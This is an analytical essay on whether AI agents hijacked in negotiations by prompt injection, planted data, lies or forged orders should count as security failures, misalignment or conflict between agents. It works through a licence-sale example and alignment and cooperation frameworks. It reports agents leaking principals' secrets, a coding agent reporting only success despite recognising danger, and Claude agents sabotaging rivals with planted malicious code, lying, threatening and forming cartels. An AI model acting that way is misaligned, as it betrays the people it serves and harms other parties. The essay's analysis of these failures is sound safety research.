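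Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* draws a cleaner line between failures that start with an attacker and failures that start with the agent. The company's revised taxonomy adds a heading, "Agentic Autonomy Failures", in response to agents that widen their own permissions, replace their goals or game the measure of their success. It also merges prompt injection with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its restrictions. An agent that keeps acting on an old injection could still fit both headings.

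### Persuasion that breaks no rule of access

Suppose the seller's agent falsely warns that the ordinary licence will stop working next month. It sends the warning under its own name, through the channel the buyer opened for offers. It has permission to send messages there, and the warning contains no command. A system that checks only who may send what would let the warning through.

The security reply is that being allowed to write something does not give a person authority over its effects. Bryan and colleagues describe an agent that helps with performance reviews and uses coworkers' comments. Loose permissions let an employee add praise for themselves, and the agent gives them a better review. The employee had no authority to add these entries, even though the software allowed it. Bryan and colleagues classify this as a security failure, "Targeted knowledge base poisoning", even when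 the entries contain praise but no instructions.

A coworker who is entitled to comment might write the same false praise as a favour. Authorisation then no longer distinguishes abuse from honest use, so the case for calling it a security failure has to rest on the deception. Security has long covered tricks on people as well as on machines. Hammond and colleagues list "Social Engineering at Scale", in which agents manipulate humans, alongside "Vulnerable AI Agents". It would be odd to treat a lie to a purchasing clerk as a security matter but not the same lie to the agent that replaced the clerk.

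Microsoft's red team found session context contamination highly effective and hard to detect, because neither the planted data nor any later step looks clearly abnormal by itself. This finding also supports a test that considers more than access.

The security label fits truthful persuasion less well. If the seller's agent correctly mentions that a competitor has bought the premium product, and the buyer's agent changes its decision, nobody has lied or crossed a boundary. Microsoft's definition of contamination could still apply, because it requires only an adversary and data that biases the agent's reasoning. But it could then also apply to a great deal of advertising, and the sender would count as an adversary only because it has an interest in a sale.

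A leaked secret is easier to classify as a security failure, because the principal has told the agent what to keep private. In Li and Shi's used-car example, the buyer asked for the lowest acceptable price, and the seller's agent revealed it despite instructions not to. This is a loss of confidentiality even if the buyer asked honestly. Microsoft likewise counts it as a failure when an agent reveals its tools or the structure of its instructions to someone who asks directly.

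### A seller's agent that bargains hard

Now suppose the seller's agent refuses every offer below 95, and the buyer's agent gives in. The buyer has done badly, but this is not a security failure, because the seller is entitled to set its own price. Its refusal also leaves the decision with the buyer's agent, whereas a planted order from head office takes it away. Both sides in any negotiation try to influence each other, so the authority test has to be about who controls the decision.

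Bluffing is a harder case for the deception test. If the seller's agent deceives the buyer's agent by falsely claiming that 95 is its company's lowest price, the test would count the sale as a security failure. But people bluff this way in ordinary haggling, and few would report it to a security team. A defender of the view could limit the test to lies about things like identity or whether a product will keep working. That seems workable, but the limit comes from the customs of bargaining rather than the idea of a security boundary.

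If the buyer had also told its agent never to pay more than 60, the agent would have broken a rule by paying 95, much as the used-car agent did by revealing the secret price. But the seller's agent would only have made an offer, perhaps without knowing about the rule. If that counts as an attack, any agent that negotiates badly has a security vulnerability. A payment limit outside the agent's control would block the purchase, but it would also block an honest offer at 95.

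Hammond and colleagues put bargaining under information asymmetries, not security. They put deception there too, and coercion under conflict, though they allow that their risk factors may overlap. They expect that agents able to exploit others could bring their owners huge financial or political advantages, and might learn an opponent's weaknesses through repeated dealings. After a hundred negotiations, a seller's agent might know which true remarks make the buyer's agent concede. It could exploit this without a false statement or a planted command, so neither the deception test nor the authority test would catch it.

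## The case for filing it as misalignment with the principal

When a seller's agent wins a concession with true remarks, it has not broken into anything, but the buyer's agent has still failed to get what it was sent for. People who file such cases under misalignment start from that failure. The buyer delegated the purchase so that an agent would pursue the licence at 60 on its behalf. An investigator will want to know whether a forged order, a lie or a well-chosen fact made the agent stop, but the result for the buyer is the same in all three cases.

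On this view, the fault lies in the buyer's agent. The seller's agent was always going to push for the seller, and a stranger on a public code project can send any text. It would be odd to call an agent loyal if it serves its principal only until somebody suggests otherwise, because it is obeying whoever spoke last.

### Loyalty under pressure

Developers usually train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, but Huang and colleagues point out that these goals do not determine how an agent should protect its principal against another party. Suppose the seller asks the buyer's agent how flexible the buyer is on price. A frank answer is honest and very helpful to the seller, but it weakens the buyer's position. Huang and colleagues therefore define loyalty separately. A loyal agent passes their manipulation test by basing its decisions only on authorised material, and it also withholds private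 information that the other side could exploit.

In these tests, an agent's ability did not guarantee its loyalty to its user. GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, scored 58% for progress on its user's task but leaked 37% of the private information, weighted by how much harm each item could do. Both models now have successors, so the results are weak evidence about the best current agents.

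Huang and colleagues also mark an agent down for making the right decision for the wrong reasons. With their default settings, a correct choice based entirely on authorised evidence scores 1, the same choice based on planted evidence scores 0.5, and a wrong choice scores −0.5 at best. If the buyer's agent picks the licence at 60 because an invented review praised it, the buyer loses nothing this time, but the next invented review may praise the premium product.

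Loyalty includes what an agent would do in situations it has not yet faced. A client learns little about an estate agent's loyalty from sales in which nobody offered them anything. Similarly, a buyer learns little about its AI agent's loyalty from a hundred purchases in which no seller tried to influence it. A hostile message tests that loyalty, and an agent that fails the test may have had the same weakness all along.

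### Behaviour or intent

Whether this weakness counts as misalignment depends on the definition. By a behavioural definition, an agent is aligned if it acts according to its principal's preferences, so we can judge its alignment without knowing how the message worked. The buyer preferred the licence at 60, and the agent could have bought it but bought something else, so the agent was misaligned in that purchase.

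The best-known alternative defines alignment by intent. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, calls an AI aligned with an operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) explains that this definition is about the AI's motives, so more knowledge or ability would not make the AI more aligned. In his example, an assistant thinks H likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned because it was trying to get what H wanted and was only wrong about what that was. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he more specifically called this "intent alignment".

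The two definitions give different answers for several versions of the licence sale.

| What the buyer's agent does | By behaviour | By intent |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the premium product because it takes a forged order for the buyer's own | Misaligned | Aligned |
| Pays 95 because it believes a lie about the seller's lowest price | Misaligned | Aligned |
| Knows that an order comes from the seller's side and obeys it anyway | Misaligned | Misaligned |
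| Pays 95 because the seller really will take no less | Aligned | Aligned |

So the behavioural definition covers every turned agent, while the intent definition may leave out the large share that were fooled.

Christiano's post still leaves some room for the misalignment view. He expects an aligned AI to try to find out what its operator wants, and to decide whether to ask by weighing how much the decision matters, how sure it is and how annoying the question would be. The buyer told its agent to get a licence at 60. The seller's offer then includes an instruction to order a product at twice that price, with features the buyer has no use for. An agent that was trying to do what the buyer wanted would have good reason to check with the buyer. If it doesn't, that is some evidence that it wasn't trying to do what the buyer wanted, although Christiano allows that an aligned AI can also misjudge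 when to ask.

Christiano adds that alignment is hard to talk about at very low levels of ability. If an assistant cannot recognise its operator, it may not be meaningful to ask whether the two are aligned. He was thinking of systems much weaker than today's agents, but today's agents have a version of this weakness. Unit 42 found that language models cannot reliably tell a developer's instructions from hostile input. An agent that accepts any convincing forgery as the buyer's instruction is trying to serve the buyer only in a limited sense.

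Christiano calls his definition "extremely imprecise", partly because nobody quite knows how to apply words like "intention" to an AI system. He thinks a broader definition would also be defensible, but he prefers the narrow one because the broader one includes many problems that he considered much less urgent and thought would probably need different techniques. The argument from urgency has weakened since 2018, now that agents spend money and publish code, but those problems may still need different techniques.

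### Misuse, misalignment and mistakes

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the risks of very capable AI partly by what the system knows. In misuse, a user deliberately gets the system to cause harm that its developer did not intend. In misalignment, the system causes harm knowing that the developer did not intend it. In a mistake, the system causes harm without realising it. Structural risks come from many parties interacting, without any one of them being at fault.

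A hijacked agent does not fit neatly into any of these. The case resembles misuse in that a hostile person or agent is behind the harm, but the user in the licence sale is the buyer, who asked for nothing harmful. If the buyer's agent took the forged order as genuine, its purchase is a mistake, like the paper's example of an agent that runs a power grid and overloads a line because it did not know the line needed maintenance.

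The purchase would be misalignment only if the agent knew it was acting against its principal. In Triedman and colleagues' tests, the Crew AI coding agent recognised the danger but reported only success, so it was not simply fooled. DeepMind's definition also refers to the developer's intent. The principal here is a customer, but a developer will normally intend the agent to serve its customer.

Shah and colleagues expect many real cases to fall into more than one group, but under their definitions misalignment is the better label for only some turned agents, probably a minority.

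### One purchase in a delegation game

The behavioural definition of alignment corresponds to what Sourbut and colleagues call control in their delegation games. They divide control into alignment, which is how similar the agent's preferences are to the principal's, and capability, which is how well the agent achieves whatever it prefers.

Their example is a pair of self-driving cars. One takes the motorway although its passenger prefers the scenic beach road, which is an alignment problem. The other may take the wrong road because it cannot work out which route is best, which is a capability problem.

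The capability of an agent compares the payoff it got with the best and worst it could have got, given what the other players did:

capability = (u − u_min) / (u_max − u_min)

All three payoffs are measured by the agent's own preferences. Suppose that all four outcomes of the licence sale were open to the buyer's agent, and that it took the licence at 95. If the agent still had the buyer's preferences, it got 5 when it could have had anything from −20 to 40:

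(5 + 20) / (40 + 20) = 25/60 ≈ 0.42

The agent's alignment is 1 because it has the same preferences as the buyer. On this description, the agent was on the buyer's side but did the job badly.

Now suppose the message led the agent to take on the seller's preferences instead. The licence at 95 is worth 55 to the seller, the most that any outcome offers, and the worst outcome is worth 0. The agent's capability is therefore 55/55 = 1. Its alignment with the buyer takes more work to calculate:

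alignment = 1 − ½ ‖û − u‖

Here û is the principal's normalised payoffs and u is the agent's. Normalisation is necessary because different numbers can express the same preferences. If the buyer doubled all its payoffs or added 10 to each, it would still rank every choice the same way. Sourbut and colleagues remove such differences by subtracting a constant from each set of payoffs and dividing by the size of what remains. They allow several ways of choosing the constant and measuring the size. The simplest is to subtract the average and use ordinary (Euclidean) length, counting the four outcomes equally.

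The buyer's payoffs average 6.25, and the length after subtraction is about 43.2. For the seller, the figures are 26.25 and about 39.6.

| Outcome | Buyer's payoff | Normalised | Seller's payoff | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | −0.14 | 0 | −0.66 |
| Licence at 60 | 40 | 0.78 | 20 | −0.16 |
| Licence at 95 | 5 | −0.03 | 55 | 0.73 |
| Premium product at 120 | −20 | −0.61 | 30 | 0.09 |

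The distance between the two normalised columns is about 1.49, so the alignment is 1 − 1.49/2, or about 0.26. The scale runs from 0 for opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones. The seller's preferences score above 0 because the two companies agree on some things, such as preferring the licence at 60 to no deal.

The same purchase could therefore have been made by an agent that was perfectly aligned but 42% capable, or by one that was fully capable but poorly aligned. Sourbut and colleagues designed their measures of alignment and capability so that any level of one can occur with any level of the other, so the purchase alone cannot show which description is right. A longer record might, because an agent with the seller's preferences would take the licence at 95 whenever it could, while a clumsy agent with the buyer's preferences should sometimes get it for 60. Sourbut and colleagues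 also study how to estimate the measures from limited observations.

The calculation for the premium product is less friendly to the idea that the agent switched sides.

| Purchase | What the agent prefers | Capability | Alignment with the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence at 95 | What the buyer prefers | 0.42 | 1 |
| Licence at 95 | What the seller prefers | 1 | 0.26 |
| Premium product | What the buyer prefers | 0 | 1 |
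| Premium product | What the seller prefers | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Premium product | Only to carry out the order in the message | 1 | 0.08 |

An agent with the seller's preferences would have chosen the licence at 95, which earns the seller 55, over the premium product, which earns it 30. The last row assigns a payoff of 1 to the purchase the message ordered and 0 to everything else. These payoffs fit an injected command better than the seller's preferences do, because they describe an agent that follows an order without wanting what the seller wants. They also give the lowest alignment in the table.

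The model handles hard bargaining, which caused trouble for the security view, without needing a rule about which tactics are fair. If the seller really will not sell below 95, the licence at 60 is no longer available and the buyer's agent can get at most 5. Its capability is then (5 + 20)/(5 + 20) = 1 and its alignment is 1, so there is no control problem.

Deception, by contrast, lowers measured capability. If the seller would have accepted 60 but its agent lied about this, the buyer's agent missed an available deal, and its capability falls back to 0.42. The measure does not reflect why an agent chose badly, so being deceived counts the same as making an arithmetic error. A defender of the misalignment label can say that the lie caused a control problem, but cannot use this model to say that it made the buyer's agent misaligned.

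Each agent's preferences are also given at the start of the game, and no move lets one agent change another's. An analyst would need two games to describe an agent whose aims were changed by a message halfway through a negotiation, one for before the message and one for after.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers have to decide how their models should treat other agents, and two have published their answers. In January 2026, Anthropic released a constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. The constitution lists Claude's principals as Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. Everyone else in a conversation is a non-principal, including other AI agents. In one example, which is close to the licence sale, Claude negotiates for one person against an agent that represents another.

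Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in such a negotiation without representing its interests. Claude does not have to follow the other agent's instructions and may treat it with suspicion if it becomes hostile. Claude should treat instructions in an email, document or search result as information rather than orders. When one Claude directs several others, it should treat what they send back the same way, which the orchestrators in Triedman and colleagues' tests failed to do.

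Anthropic gives a reason for this that resembles the argument about loyalty. It says Claude's good conduct has to be especially robust because many people work hard and repeatedly to make it misbehave, using false contexts, impersonation and clever arguments. Conduct that is good only when everyone involved is friendly would not meet that standard.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The edition of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) ranked the sources of instructions in a chain of command, with fixed root rules first, then system, developer and user messages, then guidelines. The lowest level, "No Authority", included messages from tools and any quoted or untrusted text. A message from a seller's agent would normally arrive in one of those forms.

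That edition also contained the clearest precedent for the misalignment label. Under the heading "Misaligned goals", OpenAI listed three reasons an assistant might pursue the wrong objective: misalignment, misunderstanding the task, and "being misled by a third party". Its example of the last was an assistant following malicious instructions hidden in a website. OpenAI (2025) had already used this heading in the February edition.

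OpenAI has since dropped that classification. On 29 October 2026, it reorganised the Model Spec around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the new list of risks separates manipulation by third parties from failures that originate with the model and from harmful instructions by users or developers. Mowshowitz, a writer who compared the two editions, accepts the separate category for third parties but would have kept misaligned goals and errors of execution apart, whereas OpenAI has merged them.

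The duty to resist, however, remains with the model. Mowshowitz found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that it now belongs to the section on faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI therefore classes manipulation as an outside threat and resistance to it as part of being faithful. The two are compatible, just as a bank can list forgery as an outside threat and still expect its clerks to check signatures.

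Agents need to act on some of what they read, so they can't simply ignore everything from outside, even though security engineers could enforce much of that rule with software. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* explain, in the notes on October 2025 changes, that a model may sometimes treat a tool's output as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user intends and avoids unwanted side effects. If a coding tool reports that the agent must run a set-up step first, the user probably wants the agent to run it, but a buyer probably doesn't want the agent to order the premium product just because a seller's agent reports that the buyer must order it first. Both messages are instructions from outside, so the agent has to consider what its principal wants in order to treat them differently. This is arguably the best evidence in either company's documents for calling the failure misalignment.

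OpenAI's research on ranking instructions also supports this view. OpenAI groups prompt injection with requests for forbidden content and attempts to extract private information, and attributes all three to the same root cause, that "the model may follow the wrong instruction". Its remedy is to train models to prioritize the most trusted instructions.

None of this proves that a turned agent is misaligned. Both documents describe intended conduct, and OpenAI acknowledged in October 2025 that its models did not yet fully live up to the Model Spec. A model can also fall short of intended conduct without being misaligned. For example, OpenAI filed an incorrect medicine dosage under "Execution errors" in the same edition.

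### The deceived employee

A clerk who pays a forged invoice has been fooled, and hardly anyone would call the clerk disloyal. American agency law similarly separates the duty of loyalty from the duty of care. By this standard, most turned agents have at worst been careless, so calling them misaligned wrongly implies that they were disloyal.

The comparison with the clerk has become more apt as attacks have changed. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks fraudsters use on people, more than simple attempts to override a prompt. An agent resembles the clerk more closely when the injection it believes looks like a plausible business email.

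One answer is that employers judge clerks by how easily they are fooled. An elaborate forgery might deceive anyone, but a clerk who pays every invoice marked "urgent" will lose the job. This is true, but the employer would probably call that clerk careless rather than disloyal, so the answer shows that the failure is serious but not that it concerns loyalty.

A better answer is that an agent's assignment is just more text in its input, so a planted line might replace the assignment itself. A forged invoice can't do that to a clerk. It changes only what the clerk believes, and the clerk still knows who the employer is and wants to keep the job. Whether planted text replaces the assignment inside a model has to be tested by experiment. If it does, the comparison with the clerk fails.

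The objection also does not apply to agents that nobody deceived. The agent in Li and Shi's used-car sale gave away its owner's secret price because the buyer asked for it, and an employee who did the same could not easily claim to have been deceived.

A defender of the behavioural definition can answer the objection more bluntly by dropping the idea of blame. Calling an agent misaligned then means only that it did not act as its principal preferred, which is true of an agent that was fooled. The label then fits every turned agent, but also many others. If the buyer's agent had misread a decimal point and paid 95 for the licence without a message from anyone, it would be misaligned in the same sense.

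## The case for filing it as conflict between agents

A buyer's agent that misreads a decimal point and one that acts on a seller's lie may both pay 95 for the licence, but in the second case somebody deliberately caused the mistake and profited from it. People who file turned agents under conflict start with that other party. In their view, two companies with different interests dealt with each other through their agents, and one gained at the other's expense by attacking the other's agent.

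On this view, the clash of interests causes the attack, and making the buyer's agent more faithful does not remove that clash. The seller earns 20 from the licence at a price of 60 and 55 at a price of 95, so a message that moves the price from 60 to 95 is worth 35 to it. If each message costs 0.35 to write and send, it pays for itself as long as it works more than once in 100 attempts (0.35/35 = 0.01). The seller would therefore still have reason to attack a buyer's agent that resists 98 attempts out of 100, though not one that nobody could fool.

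The seller's agent may also be perfectly loyal. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, point out that agents perfectly aligned with their owners would still clash, because the owners want different things. If the seller does not mind lying, an agent that lies well is a good agent by the seller's standards. Aligning every agent better with its owner might therefore make attackers more diligent, even if it also made their victims more careful.

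The buyer can do little about the seller's side of this. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems that one organisation governs from those that several organisations share. An organisation can change any agent in its own system, but not every agent in a shared one, where Reid and colleagues expect new failures to come from misaligned incentives. *Institutional AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that conflict is not a failure in the traditional sense. On this account, agents attack because they benefit from it, and may do so even if their training discouraged it.

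### Agents with incompatible goals

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers asked three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one program, each in a different language, without mentioning the other copies. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work.

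Nobody had asked for an attack or planted an instruction, so this is good evidence that incompatible goals can be enough to start one. It is weaker evidence about how the attacks end, because the outcomes differed between models even though the goals were equally incompatible in every run. Across 120 runs per model, 98% of those with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most of those with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The agents also mostly attacked one another's accounts and programs, and did not try to persuade a rival to work against its own instructions.

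Another experiment in the same work tested different agents against the same scripted liar. Each agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted informants, one of which lied at a fixed rate. At higher rates, Mythos 5 still got about 85% of its decisions right, but the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. How much a liar reduces an agent's accuracy therefore depends heavily on the agent, whatever the liar's incentive.

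A defence designed only to protect the victim may create new attackers. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude began to lie, threaten rivals, refuse refunds and form illegal cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this partly to the resistance training and partly to training specific to business. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of the training of Opus 4.8, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

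### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's main report, Hammond and colleagues give the most developed scheme for classifying failures between agents. They sort failures by whether we want the agents to cooperate and, if we do, by how closely the agents' objectives match.

| Do we want cooperation? | Agents' objectives | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The same | Miscoordination |
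| Yes | Different but overlapping | Conflict |
| Yes | Completely opposed | None |
| No | Any | Collusion |

In a demonstration of miscoordination, two driving models shared the goal of letting an ambulance through, but one had learned to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

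The row for completely opposed objectives is empty because one side can gain only what the other loses, so cooperation cannot help them both. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as AI systems get better at communicating. But conflict and collusion could get worse, since more capable agents will be better at pursuing aims that clash with what we want from the group.

Hammond and colleagues separately list seven risk factors that make such failures more likely. Multi-agent security is one, and information asymmetries, where one agent knows something another does not, are another. The rest are the effects of how agents are connected, training or competition that favours unwanted behaviour, feedback loops between agents that adapt to each other, difficulty in making credible commitments or trusting others, and emergent agency (goals or abilities that only the group has).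 These factors are largely independent of the agents' goals. An information asymmetry, for example, can lead to miscoordination between agents on the same team or to conflict between rivals.

### The licence sale and the Pareto frontier

Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome off the Pareto frontier when the parties have mixed interests. They acknowledge that the word is often used more narrowly. Their definition covers the depletion of a shared fishery as well as wars and lawsuits.

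The licence at 95 is on the frontier because no other outcome in the example is better for both the buyer and the seller. A lower price would help the buyer, but the seller would lose exactly as much. If the seller's agent lies to get 95, the lie costs the buyer 35, but it isn't conflict by this definition.

Selling the premium product at 120 is off the frontier because selling the licence at 95 would leave each company 25 better off. Any licence price from 70 to 120 would be better for at least one company and worse for neither.

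| What happens | Did the seller's side turn the buyer's agent? | On the frontier? | Conflict by the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest bargaining ends at 60 | No | Yes | No |
| Honest bargaining breaks down, with no deal | No | No | Yes |
| A lie gets the buyer's agent to pay 95 | Yes | Yes | No |
| A forged order gets it to buy the premium product | Yes | No | Yes |

Conflict under this definition therefore depends on waste rather than betrayal. Two honest agents that fail to agree are in conflict because they lose a joint gain of 60. The lie that raises the price to 95 wastes nothing, because the two companies still share the 60. Once they have agreed to trade the licence, their interests in the price are completely opposed, and the scheme's row for completely opposed interests contains no failure.

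A defender of the conflict label could object that attacks and defences cost money. Suppose the seller spends 3 on devising the lie, and the buyer spends 2 on checks that fail to catch it. The payoffs are then 3 for the buyer and 52 for the seller, and both would have done better trading at 95 without these costs. The outcome is off the frontier, so it counts as conflict.

Distrust can also prevent trade. Hammond and colleagues cite Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars, in which a buyer who cannot trust the seller may refuse even a good car. Suppose that honest sellers offer the licence at 60, and dishonest ones always succeed in selling the premium product at 120. If a fraction *q* of sellers are dishonest, the buyer can expect

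40(1 − *q*) − 20*q* = 40 − 60*q*

The buyer should stay away if *q* is more than two-thirds, and the honest sellers then lose their sales too. But if the dishonest sellers only raise the price to 95, the buyer still gains 5 from each of them, so it never has reason to leave. The definition doesn't cover this kind of betrayal, which is also the least likely to drive buyers away.

By these replies, the betrayal counts as conflict because of its side effects. If the lie wasted nothing and nobody ever suspected it, the sale at 95 would be back on the frontier, even though the buyer would still be 35 worse off than it should have been.

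Even the premium purchase counts as conflict only if we use the companies' payoffs. Hammond and colleagues define the frontier by whether the agents could be better off. Suppose the buyer's agent now wants only to carry out the forged order. The premium purchase gives it everything it wants, and any other outcome would make it worse off, so by the agents' own aims this purchase is on the frontier too. Such a complete takeover would end the conflict between the agents and leave only the one between the companies. In Sourbut and colleagues' terms, the buyer would have a control problem, but the agents would have no cooperation problem.

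### Conflict in the everyday sense

Most people would say two parties are in conflict if their interests clash and one acts against the other, whether or not the outcome is on the Pareto frontier. By that standard, the lie that raises the price to 95 is part of a conflict, and so is the forged order for the premium product.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues seem to use the word this way. They built a simulated town in which AI agents could punch, intimidate or steal from one another, or set fire to buildings, and they classed these crimes as conflict in the Foundation's sense. But a theft that only moves credits between agents is a transfer, like the extra 35 in the licence sale. It wastes nothing by itself, so only the everyday sense of conflict covers it.

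The everyday sense of conflict is too broad, because it also covers hard bargaining. A seller that openly refuses to go below 95 has interests that clash with the buyer's, and it acts on them at the buyer's expense. We could limit the label to attacks that use deception or usurp the buyer's authority, but the security view already uses those tests. The everyday sense avoids the Pareto problem, but it can't distinguish betrayal from hard bargaining without borrowing from the security view.

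The conflict label also fits badly when the agents' principals are not in conflict. In Google's repository, both agents worked for the same maintainers, and the only conflict was with the outsider who wrote the text. A seller's agent that unknowingly copies a forged order from a supplier's product sheet has not attacked anyone, even if its company profits from the sale.

The conflict view suggests making attacks unprofitable, a remedy the other two views tend to neglect. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested a version of this and found that punishment did not deter the agents that received it. In one study, the typical sanctioned agent committed its next crime after only one hour of simulated time. This is a narrow test, because most of those crimes came from a single agent whose assigned personality favoured confrontation, and every agent ran on a Grok model. A company might respond to a fine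 even if its agent did not.

A system that refused harmful actions before they took effect prevented every crime it covered. Two of the paper's authors designed the underlying protocol, though they published their plans and data. But the system would not have helped the buyer much, because it only refuses forbidden actions and cannot judge whether a permitted message is misleading. The seller's lie would get through as an ordinary offer.

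### Vulnerability as a risk factor

Hammond and colleagues partly avoid these difficulties by not treating a vulnerability as a kind of conflict. Their three failure modes cover agents that competently pursue their objectives, and they class failures that come from agents' "incompetencies or vulnerabilities" with the risk factors.

A turned agent can therefore appear on both lists. The forged order exploits a weakness in the buyer's agent, which is a multi-agent security problem, and the resulting purchase of the premium product is a conflict. The lie that leads to the licence at 95 involves a risk factor but none of the three failure modes. Having two lists also fits the report's claim that security failures may lead to miscoordination, conflict or collusion, because a weakness does not determine what kind of failure follows.

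The case studies in Hammond and colleagues' report do not settle where turned agents belong. In one experiment, a film-reviewing agent hijacked its scorer, and the report lists this under security, with no failure mode. In another case, a trading agent trained only to make a profit learned to distort a financial benchmark and so mislead other traders. The report lists this under conflict and information asymmetries. Both agents achieved their goals by feeding false signals to someone else.

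The best support for the conflict label is that the report classifies coercion and extortion as conflict. Hammond and colleagues include threats to other people's AI systems, such as hacking a system to limit its resources, and warn that better tools for attacking and jailbreaking AI could make this form of conflict easier and more widespread. A seller that disabled the buyer's agent until the buyer paid would fit this description well, but one that tricked the agent into overpaying would fit less well because it would not be threatening anybody.

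The report's scope rule raises another difficulty. It excludes any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, so the report leaves out the alignment of individual agents. But a human salesperson could type the forged order into a product page, and the buyer's agent, now the only AI system involved, might still buy the premium product. If having an AI agent on the seller's side makes no real difference, the rule would exclude this case, even though the report has an entry on vulnerable agents.

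The same example suggests that "conflict between agents" is the wrong label, because the conflict is between the two companies. Their interests clash just as much when a person writes the message, and this clash, which the conflict view identifies as the cause, existed before either company had an agent.

### Manheim's five failure modes

An older scheme, from *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019), fits betrayal better. It starts from the fact that an agent usually pursues a metric as a measurable stand-in for its real goal. A multi-agent failure occurs when other agents' actions, malicious or not, lead an agent that could have done well to act in a way that harms its own outcome.

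If we judge the outcome by the buyer's goal, both bad purchases count as failures. The buyer's agent could have bought the licence for 60, and the seller's agent led it to do worse. If the seller really will not go below 95, paying 95 is the best the buyer's agent can do, so that sale is not a failure. This definition depends on the victim's loss, not on whether the two companies wasted anything together.

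Manheim lists five ways for such failures to happen. The examples in the last column apply them to the licence sale.

| Failure mode | How it happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Several agents change a system in a way that at least one of them did not expect | Many buyers' agents request test quotes, and the seller's pricing software takes this for demand |
| Coordination failure | Agents clash although their goals may be compatible | The agents fail to agree on a price between 40 and 100 |
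| Adversarial optimization | An opponent uses its model of the victim to select cases that the victim judges badly | The seller's agent promotes the products that the buyer's agent is worst at valuing |
| Input spoofing and filtering | An opponent puts false evidence into the victim's training data, or filters the true evidence | The seller's agent plants false reviews or hides bad ones |
| Goal co-option | An opponent controls a system that the victim runs on or relies on | The seller breaks into the buyer's system and rewrites its purchasing rules |

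In his summary, Manheim calls the third mode "adversarial misalignment" instead of "adversarial optimization". The two names reflect the dispute over labels, since an opponent causes the victim to pursue the wrong thing.

He gives a simple model of how this works. The victim wants a high value of *x* but sees only an estimate, *X*, which follows a normal distribution:

*X* ~ N(*x*, σ²(*y*))

The estimate is right on average, but its error depends on *y*. The opponent wants *x* to be low and can see *y*, so it steers the victim towards cases where the estimate is unreliable. The victim then chooses whatever looks best.

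For example, suppose the seller has ten add-ons that are worth nothing to the buyer. The buyer's agent is equally likely to value each one 30 too high or 30 too low, and its errors are independent. The chance that it overvalues at least one is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or about 99.9%. The seller's agent can describe all ten truthfully and wait for the buyer's agent to pick one it overvalues.

This kind of exploitation is hard to classify as a security failure because it involves no lie and no planted command. Manheim's real-world example is Enron, the American energy company. Electricity markets set prices by known rules, and an owner of power plants could move those prices by choosing when to schedule maintenance. Manheim notes that when Enron manipulated prices this way, it was legal.

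Prompt injection has no obvious place in the list, which is older than agents built on large language models. The name "goal co-option" fits, but the category requires the opponent to control something the victim runs on or relies on, and a seller that can only send messages has no such control. Input spoofing is closer in method, though Manheim defines it mainly in terms of the data a victim learns from. The list also doesn't cover relays, because he mostly considers two parties and leaves out agents that manipulate others indirectly.

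Manheim's scheme therefore supports treating the turning of an agent as a failure between agents, but gives less support for calling it "conflict". Coordination failure is the mode closest to conflict in the Foundation's sense. In one of his models, agents put so much into competing for a resource that they have too little left to use it well. Deliberate exploitation by an opponent falls under a different mode in his list.

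### Collusion with the attacker

A turned agent in effect works with the attacker against its own principal, which suggests collusion as a fourth label. Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and add that the word generally refers to secret cooperation at someone else's expense. *From Thinker to Society* (2026) comes closer to describing a turned agent. It describes adversaries who exploit the way agents align their goals, turning ordinary cooperation into "malicious collusion".

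But colluders normally all expect to gain. In a pricing game run by Anthropic, between three and eight agents sold the same product, each for its own profit. Given a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and without one they still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board. If rival sellers' agents kept the licence's price at 95 this way, the buyer would get the same payoff of 5 as it does after the lie, but nobody would have turned the buyer's agent against it.

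In the licence sale, only the seller gains, and the buyer's agent may believe that it is serving the buyer. If so, it resembles a purchasing clerk who pays a forged invoice more than one who colludes with the supplier for a bribe. Hammond and colleagues note that intent is hard to ascribe to simple AI systems. But defining collusion without intent or shared benefit makes an accomplice difficult to distinguish from a victim.

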